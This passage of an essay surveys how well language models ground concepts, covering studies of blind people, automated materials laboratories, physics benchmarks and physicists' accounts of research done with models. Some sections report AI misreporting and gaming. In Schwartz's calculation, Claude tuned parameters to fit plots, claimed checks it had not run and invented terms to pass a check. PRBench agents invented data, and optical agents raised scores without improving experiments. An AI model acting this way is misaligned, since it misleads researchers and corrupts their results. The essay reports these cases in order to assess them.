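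These similarities matched people's ratings of how alike two concepts are at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The arrangement of concepts also resembled patterns of activity in human brains. Xu, Zhang and colleagues concluded that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language, without grounding in the world.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. A model can learn from text that a cup is more like a mug than a horse without learning how strongly a cup or mug involves touch. One test came closer to perception because it used people's choices of the odd one out among three pictured objects. The model's representations predicted those choices 52% of the time, compared with 43% for the older method and 33% for guessing. This is a real improvement, but the match is much weaker than for word similarity.

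### Teaching a model how people rate

Some of the remaining mismatch may be easy to correct. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) compared human sensorimotor ratings with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On a test set of 1,572 English words, the distances between the model's ratings correlated with the distances between people's ratings at only 0.19. After they trained the model further on human ratings of 2,358 words, the correlation rose to 0.72. For the word "shouter", the retrained model correctly gave high ratings to hearing and to the mouth.

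Wu, Conde and colleagues describe the result as a more embodied and grounded representation. A simpler explanation is that the model learned how people use the rating scale. Ratings of one set of words contain little information about how other things smell or feel, so the model must already have known most of what it needed. The pattern of improvement fits this explanation. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the English score to 0.58, but training on similar information in a question-and-answer format barely helped with ratings.

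Taste improved less than most features, from 0.36 to 0.56. This may be because people give most words a taste rating close to zero, which leaves little variation for a model to learn. The extra training gave the model more human reports to learn from but did not give it a sense of taste.

### What people born blind know about appearance

People born blind learn about colour largely from what others say, which makes them a real counterpart to Mary in her black-and-white room. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) had 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people sort the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' arrangements correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

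Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but the kind of animal is a poor guide to colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions, they should have known colour best, because sighted people described their colour groups in a word or two, such as "white" or "grey", but needed long and varied descriptions for shapes.

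The mistakes support this conclusion. Half of the blind participants said that a hippo has fur, a sensible guess about a land mammal. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear differs most in shape, most sighted participants chose the wolf and most blind participants chose the gorilla. In one case, inference was more accurate than sight. 55% of blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, compared with 20% of sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

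A language model has read far more descriptions than any person hears, so it is probably better than a blind person at recalling the colours of familiar animals. For an animal that nobody has described, it would have to infer its appearance from the kind of animal it is, and could make the same sort of mistake as with the hippo.

Blind people also know general facts about colour. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that they know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes later research in which blind people, much like sighted people, used the category of completely new objects to predict how colour works in them.

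Hauptman and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 to guess how many colours each of 60 objects has. Half of the objects, such as a fairy-tale book, use colour to attract attention or convey information. The other half, such as an instruction manual, do not need colour. All three gave higher guesses for the first half. Sighted people's guesses correlated at 0.72 with the average of a separate sighted group, and blind people's guesses correlated with the same average at 0.59. Both groups' guesses correlated with GPT-4's at 0.50.

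GPT-4's figure may be lower partly because the average of 40 sighted people contains less random variation than one model's answers. A more detailed analysis compared the differences within pairs of similarly shaped objects, such as the two books. GPT-4 agreed with blind people at 0.60 on these differences, but with sighted people at only 0.23. With 30 pairs the contrast is only suggestive, but it would be expected if sighted people partly remember what they have seen while blind people and GPT-4 rely on language.

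Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind people took less account of colour than sighted people when judging how similar objects were, even when they knew, for example, that bananas are yellow. This resembles the models' failure to mention sensory properties that they could rate correctly. Experience may therefore affect which facts come to mind, as well as which facts a person knows.

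Comparing blind people with language models has the same limit as the tests of interactional expertise, because blind people lack only one sense. Even so, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people differ in the finer details of their knowledge, most of all for animals, though they share much of it.

### From average reports to a particular sensation

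A model whose ratings match people's averages can predict how people generally report a sensation, but an average is a poor guide to any one person, as with preferred coffee temperatures. In the property-listing experiment, individuals' answers correlated with each other at about 0.28, so even a model that reproduced the true average exactly would correlate with one person's answers at only √0.28, or about 0.53. Marjieh and colleagues tested only population averages and left individual differences to later work.

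Whether a model can judge a new stimulus depends on what is already known about similar ones. A model can place an unfamiliar shade between two familiar ones because the shade's colour code lies between theirs. Flavours have no such code, so someone may have to taste a new flavour before a model can judge it, just as someone may have to smell an unfamiliar chemical.

Two reports of a sensation can match without matching experiences behind them. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that people with this condition link colours to emotions in nearly the same way as people with full colour vision, whether they see the colours or only read their names. GPT-4 is a more extreme example. When Hauptman and colleagues asked it to explain its guess about the instruction manual, its answer began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color", as a sighted person's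 might, although the version they tested could not take in images.

Similarity ratings do not show what a colour feels like to the rater, even when the rater is human. Marjieh and colleagues turned GPT-4's colour ratings into a map on which similar colours lie close together, and the result was the familiar colour wheel. Reflecting the wheel in a mirror moves most of the colours but keeps every distance between them the same. If one person's experiences of colour were a mirror image of another's, their similarity ratings could therefore be identical. Philosophers have argued since John Locke about whether such a reversal is possible. Real colours are not perfectly symmetrical. The most vivid yellow, for example, is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so finer questions might reveal a simple reversal. But those questions would still compare one colour with another, and a model could learn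 the usual answers from text.

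## Models connected to laboratories and robots

Engineers can connect a language model to a thermometer, a furnace or a robot arm, though they can't give it a human palate. The main reply to the argument that a model trained on text has no contact with the world is that it can use such instruments to check its own claims. Several laboratories have tried this, and their results show which parts of the checking can be automated and which parts people still do.

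### The loop and the people in it

In an automated laboratory, software proposes an experiment, machines run it, an instrument measures the result, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next experiment. The software may be a language model, an older statistical method, or both.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the conditions that the software commands, those that the machines produce, and those that the instruments observe. Suppose an agent gives a command to cool a cup of tea in air at 20 °C, but a draught lowers the air around the cup to 17 °C and the probe reads half a degree too high. The agent has only its command and the probe's reading, and neither exactly matches the real conditions.

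When a language model is connected to a laboratory, people prepare samples, calibrate instruments, decide what counts as a result and spot artefacts, which are effects of the apparatus that look like effects of the sample. Much of the rest of the work depends on equipment that people built earlier. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) attributes much of an automated laboratory's independence to reliable scheduling software, calibrated instruments and error handling, and not to the language model alone.

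### A-Lab and its new materials

The best-known early example is A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, used it to make compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Models trained on published syntheses suggested recipes by analogy with similar materials. Robots mixed, heated and ground the powders, and an X-ray instrument measured the products. Other software estimated how much of each product was the intended compound. If the share was less than half, a planning program proposed a new recipe, using calculated reaction energies and the laboratory's earlier results. A-Lab's programs were specialised, unlike the general-purpose models that run some laboratories today.

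A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days. The original paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets, and two more after people intervened. A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new.

The dispute was mostly about what the X-ray measurements showed. When X-rays of wavelength λ strike a crystal whose layers of atoms are a distance d apart, they reflect strongly only at angles θ that satisfy

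nλ = 2d sin θ

where n is a whole number. The angles of the peaks therefore reveal the spacing of the layers, but the pattern may say little about which element sits where. In an ordered crystal, two metals might occupy alternating positions, while in a disordered one they share the same positions at random. Alternation produces extra peaks. In the simplest such arrangement, their strength relative to the main peaks is roughly

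(Z1 − Z2)² / (Z1 + Z2)²

where Z1 and Z2 are the numbers of electrons in the two kinds of atom. For magnesium and iron, with 12 and 26 electrons, the ratio is about 14%, which is easy to detect. For manganese and iron, with 25 and 26, it is 1 in 2,601, and the peaks would disappear into the noise.

A-Lab's targets came from a database that represents every compound as ordered. Leeman and colleagues found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. They also found that the automated analysis had often fitted the patterns badly or overlooked mixtures of known compounds. The analysis adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. Even an excellent match does not prove that the structure is right, because other structures can give the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues therefore argue that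 anyone who reports a new material should first show that known materials explain the measurements less well.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist, told Chemistry World (2024) that until software can handle such mixing of elements, a knowledgeable human has to work out what the laboratory made. Responding to early criticism, Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, said that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

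In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. The corrected paper therefore reports 36 successes from 57 targets, and counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. This answers much of the criticism about disorder, but only by giving up the claim to have discovered new materials.

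The robots carried out real experiments, and the measurements corrected some of the theory. A-Lab repeatedly failed to make one compound that was predicted to be stable, probably because the calculated energy of a competing compound was wrong. But no step in the automated process checked whether a product was new to science. Juelsholt (2026) reports in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that newer prediction tools still often present known disordered materials as new ordered ones.

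### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes A-Lab's successor, which uses a general-purpose language model to choose experiments. The researchers built it inside a sealed box of nitrogen because the materials they wanted to study react with air. They were looking for solids for batteries that lithium ions move through easily and that have a crystal structure called spinel.

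One GPT-5 agent looked for surprising results and designed experiments to explain them. Another looked for patterns across many samples and applied them to new combinations of metals. The laboratory made and measured 352 samples in 53 days. The table shows how people and machines divided the work:

| Step | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sample | Agents designed 263 | Designed the first 77 and 12 later ones |
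| Making the powder | Robots mixed, heated and ground it | Built the system and stepped in occasionally |
| Identifying the product | X-ray instrument and software | Sealed each sample by hand |
| Measuring conductivity | Press and electrical instrument | Helped with a partly automated process |
| Judging success | Software applied the standard | Set the standard |

One sequence of experiments shows the loop working well. A sample containing iron and a little indium conducted more than twice as well as the plain iron compound. The agent suggested that the cause was either the sample's lower lithium content, which leaves empty places for the remaining ions to move into, or a separate indium compound that had formed unnoticed. It designed a sample without indium that was still short of lithium, and the conductivity rose further, to nearly four times that of the plain compound. The other agent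 then tried the same change with manganese, and the conductivity increased about 31-fold. Chemists had already reported a similar manganese compound, so this was a rediscovery, but the agent had designed a proper control experiment and used its result.

The evidence that the agents improved over the campaign is weaker. Fei and colleagues counted a sample as successful if it was mostly spinel and had a conductivity above 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre. One of the agents' first 75 samples succeeded (1.33%), compared with four of their last 75 (5.33%). If the agents had not improved, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the later group about 19% of the time. None of the 77 samples that people designed at the start succeeded, but those samples were partly meant to test the equipment.

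Other agents have operated physics instruments. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) had an agent set up a spectrometer that uses defects in a diamond to detect signals from hydrogen nuclei. Starting from an uncalibrated instrument, the agent measured the signal's frequency to within about 1 hertz, so a person does not always have to do the calibration. But the researchers directed the work and remained responsible for the result. They recommend that people limit what an agent may change, because agents often do not know which changes to an apparatus are reasonable. They chose their six case studies from their own projects and did not measure how often such work fails.

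### What a reading adds and what it assumes

An instrument reading supplies local facts that text cannot, but to learn from it, an agent must assume that the instrument works and have a theory of what it responds to.

Conductivity is a good example. An instrument measures the electrical resistance R of a pellet of powder, and software calculates the conductivity as

σ = L / (RA)

where L is the pellet's thickness and A is its area. A pellet 1 mm thick with an area of 1 square centimetre and a resistance of 2,000 ohms has a conductivity of 0.05 mS/cm, exactly at the threshold in Fei's laboratory. If gaps in the powder doubled the resistance, the calculated conductivity would fall by half and the sample would fail, even though the material itself was good.

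The formula also treats the pellet as one material, so even a correct measurement gives the conductivity of the whole pellet, not of the spinel in question. One of the best samples reached 0.140 mS/cm, but 15 to 30% of it was a second compound of a kind known to conduct well. The agent suspected that this impurity was partly responsible for the high conductivity. It ordered several more samples to try to remove the impurity, but none was both free of it and still highly conductive.

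Some other questions needed instruments the laboratory did not have. The agents often explained differences in conductivity by the ordering of metal atoms, which had also caused trouble for A-Lab. Neither they nor a person with the same equipment could have tested this idea with the available X-ray and electrical measurements.

Several readings can sometimes expose a fault that one reading would hide. An interferometer measures a surface by combining two beams of light, and the brightness at each point depends on a phase φ, which indicates the surface's height. A common method records the brightness four times, shifting the phase by a quarter of a cycle each time. If the instrument works properly, the readings satisfy

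tan φ = (I4 − I2) / (I1 − I3)

I1 + I3 = I2 + I4

The first equation gives the phase, which the second can help check for instrument errors. Suppose the readings I1 to I4 are 143.3, 75, 56.7 and 125. Then φ is 30°, and I1 + I3 and I2 + I4 are both 200. If the lamp became 10% brighter just before the last reading, I4 would be 137.5. The first equation would then give 35.8°, which looks reasonable, but the sums would be 200 and 212.5. An agent that received only the calculated phase would have no sign of the error.

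In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference it makes to give language models measurements of specific faults in an experiment, such as a mismatch between the recorded light and what the theory of the instrument predicts. The models controlled simulated versions of three optical experiments, one of them with an interferometer. Some received only a score for how well the experiment was going, while others also received the fault measurements. The researchers kept the true answer hidden and used it to judge each decision afterwards.

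With only a score, 23.6% to 39.0% of decisions, depending on the experiment, raised the score without improving the physical result. With the extra measurements, 0.9% to 1.9% did. These percentages come from simulations, although Xu, Zheng and colleagues later ran three real instruments with procedures chosen in simulation. A real instrument can also have faults that nobody thought to simulate or write a check for.

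### Whole research projects

An experimenter has to decide which checks to make, and tests of whole projects suggest that this is harder for models than solving a clearly stated problem. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks in theoretical, computational and experimental physics. An agent receives a broad goal, as a student might from a supervisor, and has up to ten hours to find a method, get results and write a paper. The agent passes only if its numbers are right and its paper meets every requirement that the task's author considered essential.

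Each agent attempted every task three times. These are some of the results:

| Model | Numbers right | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 19.6% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 90% on several corrected sets of physics problems. The difference is partly due to the length of the tasks, since contributors reported spending an average of about 270 days on the original projects. You et al. did not give human physicists the same ten hours, so the results do not show how a person would compare.

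Physicists read all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts in one version of the test and found that nine had failed unfairly, too few to change the general result. Of the failed attempts, 48% lacked rigour and 34% lacked expert intuition, while ignorance of physics was less common. The agents often checked a result with a method that depended on the same wrong assumption. In one task, they wrote software to find a characteristic distance between galaxies. Running it on data with no sign of such a distance exposed a fault, because the software still reported a precise one.

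One experimental task involves a chain of strontium atoms that changes from a disordered to an ordered state at a certain laser setting. The agent can take measurements on a device with at most three atoms, and must use them to model much longer chains and calculate the setting. The task combines measurement and derivation, as does finding a teacup's cooling constant and then forecasting its temperature. GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts. It did not calibrate the device and took more measurements than a real experiment would allow. Because the device was simulated, the task tests whether an agent knows how to treat an instrument, not whether it can operate a physical one.

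*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at whether an agent's evidence supports its conclusion. Its 50 tasks, mostly on how matter responds to intense or very short pulses of light, involve only computation. Agents were scored on how much of the necessary work they did and rated separately on whether their investigation fully answered the question. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average score of 6.29 out of 10, but it fully answered the question in only 32.7% of attempts. Across all seven models, 83 of the 229 attempts that scored at least 8 did not fully answer the question. In some of these, the agent had misread its own results, and in others it had not shown that its method applied to the case.

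Claude Opus 5, an older model than Claude Opus 5.5, fully answered 18% of the questions on all three attempts. If it had a 32.7% chance of fully answering each question, it would do this on only about 3.5% of them, so it must answer some questions fairly reliably and others hardly ever. An automatic grader scored the answers, and physicists who reviewed a sample agreed with 82% of its judgements on individual criteria, so the percentages are approximate.

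Agents have struggled to repeat calculations from published papers, which ought to be easier because the papers describe the methods. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, March 2026) gave agents 30 physics papers and asked them to write programs that reproduced the numerical results. The best agent, using GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the methods but only 21% for the accuracy of its data, and 34% overall. No agent fully reproduced any paper, and some invented data to fill in the required files. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so these figures are weak evidence of what current agents can do. Collins found a similar gap between describing a method correctly and carrying it out among people building lasers, although in *PRBench* a computer could run every step.

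### Whether a model has to learn by acting

In all these systems, the language model had finished its training before anyone connected it to an instrument. David Silver and Richard Sutton, who work on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding the results of its actions), argue against this order in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a system trained to imitate people or satisfy human raters will inherit people's mistakes. A model trained on the writings of 300 years ago, for example, might have explained everything with Newton's mechanics, which people got beyond by running experiments. They conclude that future agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and observations, with rewards based on what happens in the world rather than on an expert's opinion of a plan.

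Some of the rewards that Silver and Sutton suggest are instrument readings, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Others are reports from people, such as whether a cake tasted good. An agent can learn from both, but only the reports need a human. Another of their suggestions, the strength of a material in a simulator, is a derivation, so an agent that learned from it would also learn the simulator's errors. An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a reward that comes from the world. The optical agents often found ways to raise a score without improving the experiment, and training on such a score could make them do this more often.

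Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, agrees that text is not enough but emphasises observation. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. At about 2 megabytes per second, the optic nerves would have carried roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in that time, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is crude because what we see usually changes little from one moment to the next, and people blind from birth also learn how objects behave.

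In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed giving a machine a world model that predicts the results of its actions. If s is an internal description of the present situation and a is a possible action, the model predicts the next situation, f(s, a). The machine then chooses the action that makes the difference

|f(s, a) − s_goal|

as small as possible, where s_goal describes the situation it wants. Meta tested this approach in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could direct a robot arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had not seen, though it did not always succeed.

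In *From Words to Worlds* (2025), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the leading models of the time rarely did better than chance at estimating distances and sizes or at predicting how an object would look from another angle. She wants models that can generate consistent three-dimensional worlds and predict how they change when someone acts in them. Such a model could help a robot plan, but its predictions would still need checking, because a generated world could look right while its forces were wrong. Similarly, a network can predict the planets' paths almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity.

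The case that language models with tools are enough is strongest for laboratory science. Nobody had trained GPT-5 on Fei's equipment, and its weights never changed, but it used the results in its prompt to design better experiments. As the results accumulated, a growing share of the agents' stated reasons came from the laboratory's own data rather than earlier literature. Silver and Sutton could reply that the lessons were lost when the campaign ended, but a laboratory can store its results and give them to the next model.

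In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) show how much a general model can do with good tools. They connected Claude Opus 5.5 to a database of about 15 million calculations on crystals and asked the model for a promising solar-cell material that nobody had tried in a cell. In 4 minutes and 20 seconds, the agent rejected its first choice because the reaction to make it would release too little energy, then found another and planned how to make it. It predicted that the material's band gap, which determines what light a material can absorb, would be 1.63 electronvolts. The researchers' more careful calculation gave 1.50.

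But the confirmation came only from another calculation. The agent found no measurement of the material's band gap, and the one group that had made the compound found that half of its zinc positions were empty, the kind of complication that misled A-Lab. Pires and colleagues point out that materials science has no equivalent of proof-checking software, so confirming that a recipe works requires a laboratory and often takes weeks.

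Robots are a harder test because the model does not receive its surroundings as a list of numbers. In Butter-Bench, published by the company Andon Labs in 2025, language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through household errands such as finding and delivering butter, while the robot's own software handled the detailed movements. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people controlling the same robot completed 95%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically to reason about physical spaces, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results support Li's complaint about spatial reasoning, but they also show that special training did not automatically fix the problem. All these models are now more than a year old, so current ones may do considerably better.

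In a test by Anthropic the same year, the model helped people program a robot dog instead of directing the robot itself. Two teams of employees without robotics experience took part, and only one could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Connecting to the robot and its sensors was one of the jobs in which Claude helped most. With only two teams, the result is suggestive at best.

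Many developers now combine the two approaches. Xu, Wang and colleagues describe robot systems in which a model trained on images and language interprets the scene and a second network, trained on recorded movements, controls the motors. The robots in Fei's laboratory could be much simpler, because engineers had fixed the position of every crucible and the agent only had to choose what went into each one. A general-purpose robot would matter more for tasks that nobody has set up in advance, such as putting a probe into a stranger's cup of tea.

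A robot can move skilfully without establishing a scientific claim. The Perseverance rover on Mars used its automatic navigation system to drive about 90% of one 32.1-kilometre stretch. Xu, Wang and colleagues note that this is evidence of how well the rover drives, not of what the rocks it reached are like. Scientists rely on the rover's instruments to study the rocks, including one that automatically detects points of interest in its readings and measures them for longer.

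## Physicists' reports of working with models

In 2026 several theorists described research they had done with language models in enough detail to show who chose the question, what the model worked out and which mistakes a person had to catch. Benchmarks record whether a model's final answer was right, but they seldom show what the physicist has to do.

### A formula for gluons

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of each outcome of a gluon collision from a number called an amplitude. Every gluon has one of two spin orientations, plus or minus. According to textbooks, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation when exactly one gluon is minus.

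In the textbook argument, each term in the calculation pairs n polarisation vectors, one for each gluon, either with each other or with momenta. With a suitable choice of reference direction, pairing any two polarisation vectors gives zero. A nonzero term would therefore have to pair every polarisation vector with a momentum, but each term contains at most n − 2 momenta, so every term is zero.

Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, described an exception. If the momenta line up in a special way, called half-collinear, the convenient choice of direction would mean dividing by zero, so the argument fails. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes how the work went from there:

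1. The physicists calculated the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. The expression for six had 32 terms.
2. GPT-5.2 Pro greatly simplified these expressions for the case where one incoming gluon decays into the others. It then spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.
3. An internal version of GPT-5.2 worked for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it.
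4. The physicists checked the formula by hand against a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones.

Apart from some standard factors, the formula is

A = ½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

where each s and t is +1 or −1, depending on the gluons' momenta. If s and t differ in any bracket, the amplitude is zero. Otherwise it is 1 or −1. For six gluons, four brackets replace the 32 terms.

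The formula also passes a test based on a general theorem. When one gluon's energy shrinks to zero, the amplitude for n gluons must become the amplitude for n − 1 gluons multiplied by a factor of the form ½(s + t). The formula does this for the last gluon because each extra gluon adds one bracket.

GPT-5.2 Pro had only four cases to work from, three to six gluons, and infinitely many formulas fit any four cases. The proof showed that its formula was correct, without the need for an experiment. No collider could have tested the formula directly, because half-collinear gluons of this kind require either complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions.

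The physicists chose the problem and knew where to look for the exception. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, makes this point and traces the idea to earlier work by Edward Witten and others. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist who was not an author, told OpenAI that he had been curious about these processes for about fifteen years and had long suspected that computers could take over the search for simple formulas. A follow-up paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extends the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

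### A proof about jammed spheres

When enough balls are squeezed into a box, they jam and the packing becomes rigid. Near that point, the packing follows power laws. The density of pairs separated by a tiny gap h is proportional to h^(−α), and the frequency of weak contact forces of size f is proportional to f^θ.

In 2014 Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues derived α and θ from three other numbers, a, b and c, in a theory of spheres in infinitely many dimensions. They found values of 0.29213 for a and 0.70787 for b, which add up to 1, but they could not prove that the sum was exactly 1.

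Parisi and Zamponi (2026), in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, report that Claude Opus 4.7 essentially found a proof by itself, in a conversation of 40 prompts. They began by having it solve the equations numerically, to confirm the sum to high precision, and asked for a proof only at the end. The proof depends on an identity:

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

D, N and K are integrals of functions in the theory. The theory already required D to equal 2N, so the left-hand side is zero. If K is not zero, 1 − a − b must be zero, so a + b = 1.

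Showing that K is not zero was the difficult part. K is positive if a certain function always stays between 0 and 1, as it did in the numerical solutions. The proof establishes that the function stays in this range by showing that it obeys a kind of equation biologists use for the spread of an advantageous gene, whose share of a population must also lie between 0 and 1.

Parisi and Zamponi pointed out inconsistencies in an early version, and the model corrected them. The two physicists also cut passages they found obscure and unnecessary. They published the full conversations, so other physicists can see how much help the model had.

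The proof also connects two theories, because a + b = 1 implies α = 1/(2 + θ), a relation that Matthieu Wyart and others had derived from the mechanical stability of a packing. But the proof assumes the 2014 equations and the existence of a solution that nobody has rigorously constructed. Experiments and simulations are still needed to test how well the theory describes real grains in three dimensions.

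### Schwartz's supervised calculation

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, tested whether a model could carry out every step of a research paper. For two weeks in December 2025, he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 using only text prompts, without editing its files or giving it his own calculations. The paper was about a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. At one value of that number, the usual approximations break down. Schwartz picked this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and so check the model's work.

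After three days he had a 20-page draft with convincing plots. He read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. When he had asked for a band showing the uncertainty in the result, Claude had left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

The most serious error was in the formula that the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had taken the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and it looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first. He took hours to work out what was wrong, but Claude fixed it after one short instruction. Claude also said it had verified results when it had not, and once invented terms to make a check succeed.

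Schwartz had GPT and Gemini review the calculations. The models caught some of each other's mistakes, but in a few places all three missed the same terms.

Schwartz found many of these errors with checks that are standard in his field, such as whether a general result reduces to the known one in a simpler case. None of the errors required an experiment or human sensation to find. Once Schwartz named a check, Claude did it in about five minutes, but it could not choose the right checks on its own. GPT-6 Astra had a similar weakness in the longer research projects that You and colleagues set.

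He estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months without AI. The paper makes new predictions, and a follow-up project is comparing them with experimental data, which is the first step in the work to depend on measurement.

In the same essay, Schwartz advises students to consider experimental science, because no amount of computing can reveal what is in a human cell or whether the San Andreas fault is growing. Answering these questions requires instruments, though not necessarily people to run them. Schwartz expects that people will still do so, because much laboratory work consists of jobs like reaching into a cramped vacuum chamber and tightening a part by feel, and a robot hand that could do this would be very difficult and expensive to build.

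### Interviews with seven theorists

By November 2026 models were finding mistakes in physicists' work too. The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans interviewed Suvrat Raju, who helped to lead TheoPhysEval, and six other theorists for *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). One of them, Andreas Karch, wrote one of the benchmark solutions that GPT-6 Astra correctly rejected. He now uses the model to review one of his old papers every day, and it nearly always returns a comment, though a comment doesn't necessarily mean the paper has an error.

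Karch keeps agents running almost 24 hours a day. Juan Maldacena, one of the field's leading figures, uses models to search the literature and to do calculations that used to be too long to attempt. Another physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original work took him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand.

Raju told Kagan-Kans that he would not make a second version of his benchmark. The contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could. Anything harder would be open research, which lacks the answer key a benchmark needs.

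Physicists also have more papers to check. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports, in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), that high-energy theory submissions to the preprint server arXiv are up about 30% on the previous year, after never rising more than 8% a year in the 20 years before.

### Taste in problems

Several physicists say that models still lack *taste*, a sense of which problems are worth working on. Chandra and colleagues report that when they asked agents to suggest new problems, the agents focused too much on details that a person might find uninteresting. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler one that is just as interesting, but they found that agents seldom did this well. Chandra and colleagues say they cannot quantify these impressions, which come from experience and conversation.

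John Sous, who helped audit the faulty benchmarks, gives a similar account in *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026). He writes that models working on a research project drift, forget what they have already established and struggle to find the next meaningful step. His example of good judgement is Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 set out to explain how electrons in a thin layer behave under a strong magnetic field. There were too many electrons for any computer to handle directly, so Laughlin guessed a formula for their collective quantum state that had the right symmetry and the right behaviour in extreme cases. The guess was correct and won him a Nobel Prize.

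Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself at a meeting covered by Physics World, argued that asking good questions is still entirely a human ability. In his view, language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, while physicists do their best work when they depart from it. The gluon case partly supports him, since it was the physicists who doubted the textbooks. But GPT-6 Astra did not change its answers on TheoPhysEval when they conflicted with the experts' solutions, so models can sometimes disagree with experts.

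"Taste" covers both judging whether a problem is interesting and predicting whether a line of research will succeed. Physicists have the final say on what is interesting, because that depends on what they care about. Researchers could test the predictions by having models and physicists choose among proposed projects and then waiting to see which ones produced results. If models did badly, the reason might be a lack of information, because physicists learn about many failed attempts only through conversation.

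### What the reports can establish

Accounts like these can show that a model did something at least once, but not how often it would succeed. Physicists seldom write about projects that failed. Schwartz mentions that most of his attempts at ambitious problems with models fail, but he describes only the success in detail.

Several of the reports also have ties to companies that sell the models. Two of the gluon paper's five authors were affiliated with OpenAI, Anthropic published Schwartz's essay, and OpenAI gives Karch an expensive subscription for free. These ties matter little for a proof, which others can check, but more for personal estimates, such as Schwartz's claim that Claude made his research ten times faster.

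Reports of what models cannot do go out of date quickly. Schwartz's list of faults describes a model from late 2025. In September 2026 Raju announced that leading models could solve about 60% of his problems, and by the time the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of them.

The physics blog 4gravitons describes a calculation that an AI system completed for roughly $1,000 as a significant next step in an existing research programme. The blog notes that this is good evidence of what an ordinary theorist can now afford to try, but little evidence about whether AI can achieve a breakthrough that defines a field.

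### A literature that disagrees with itself

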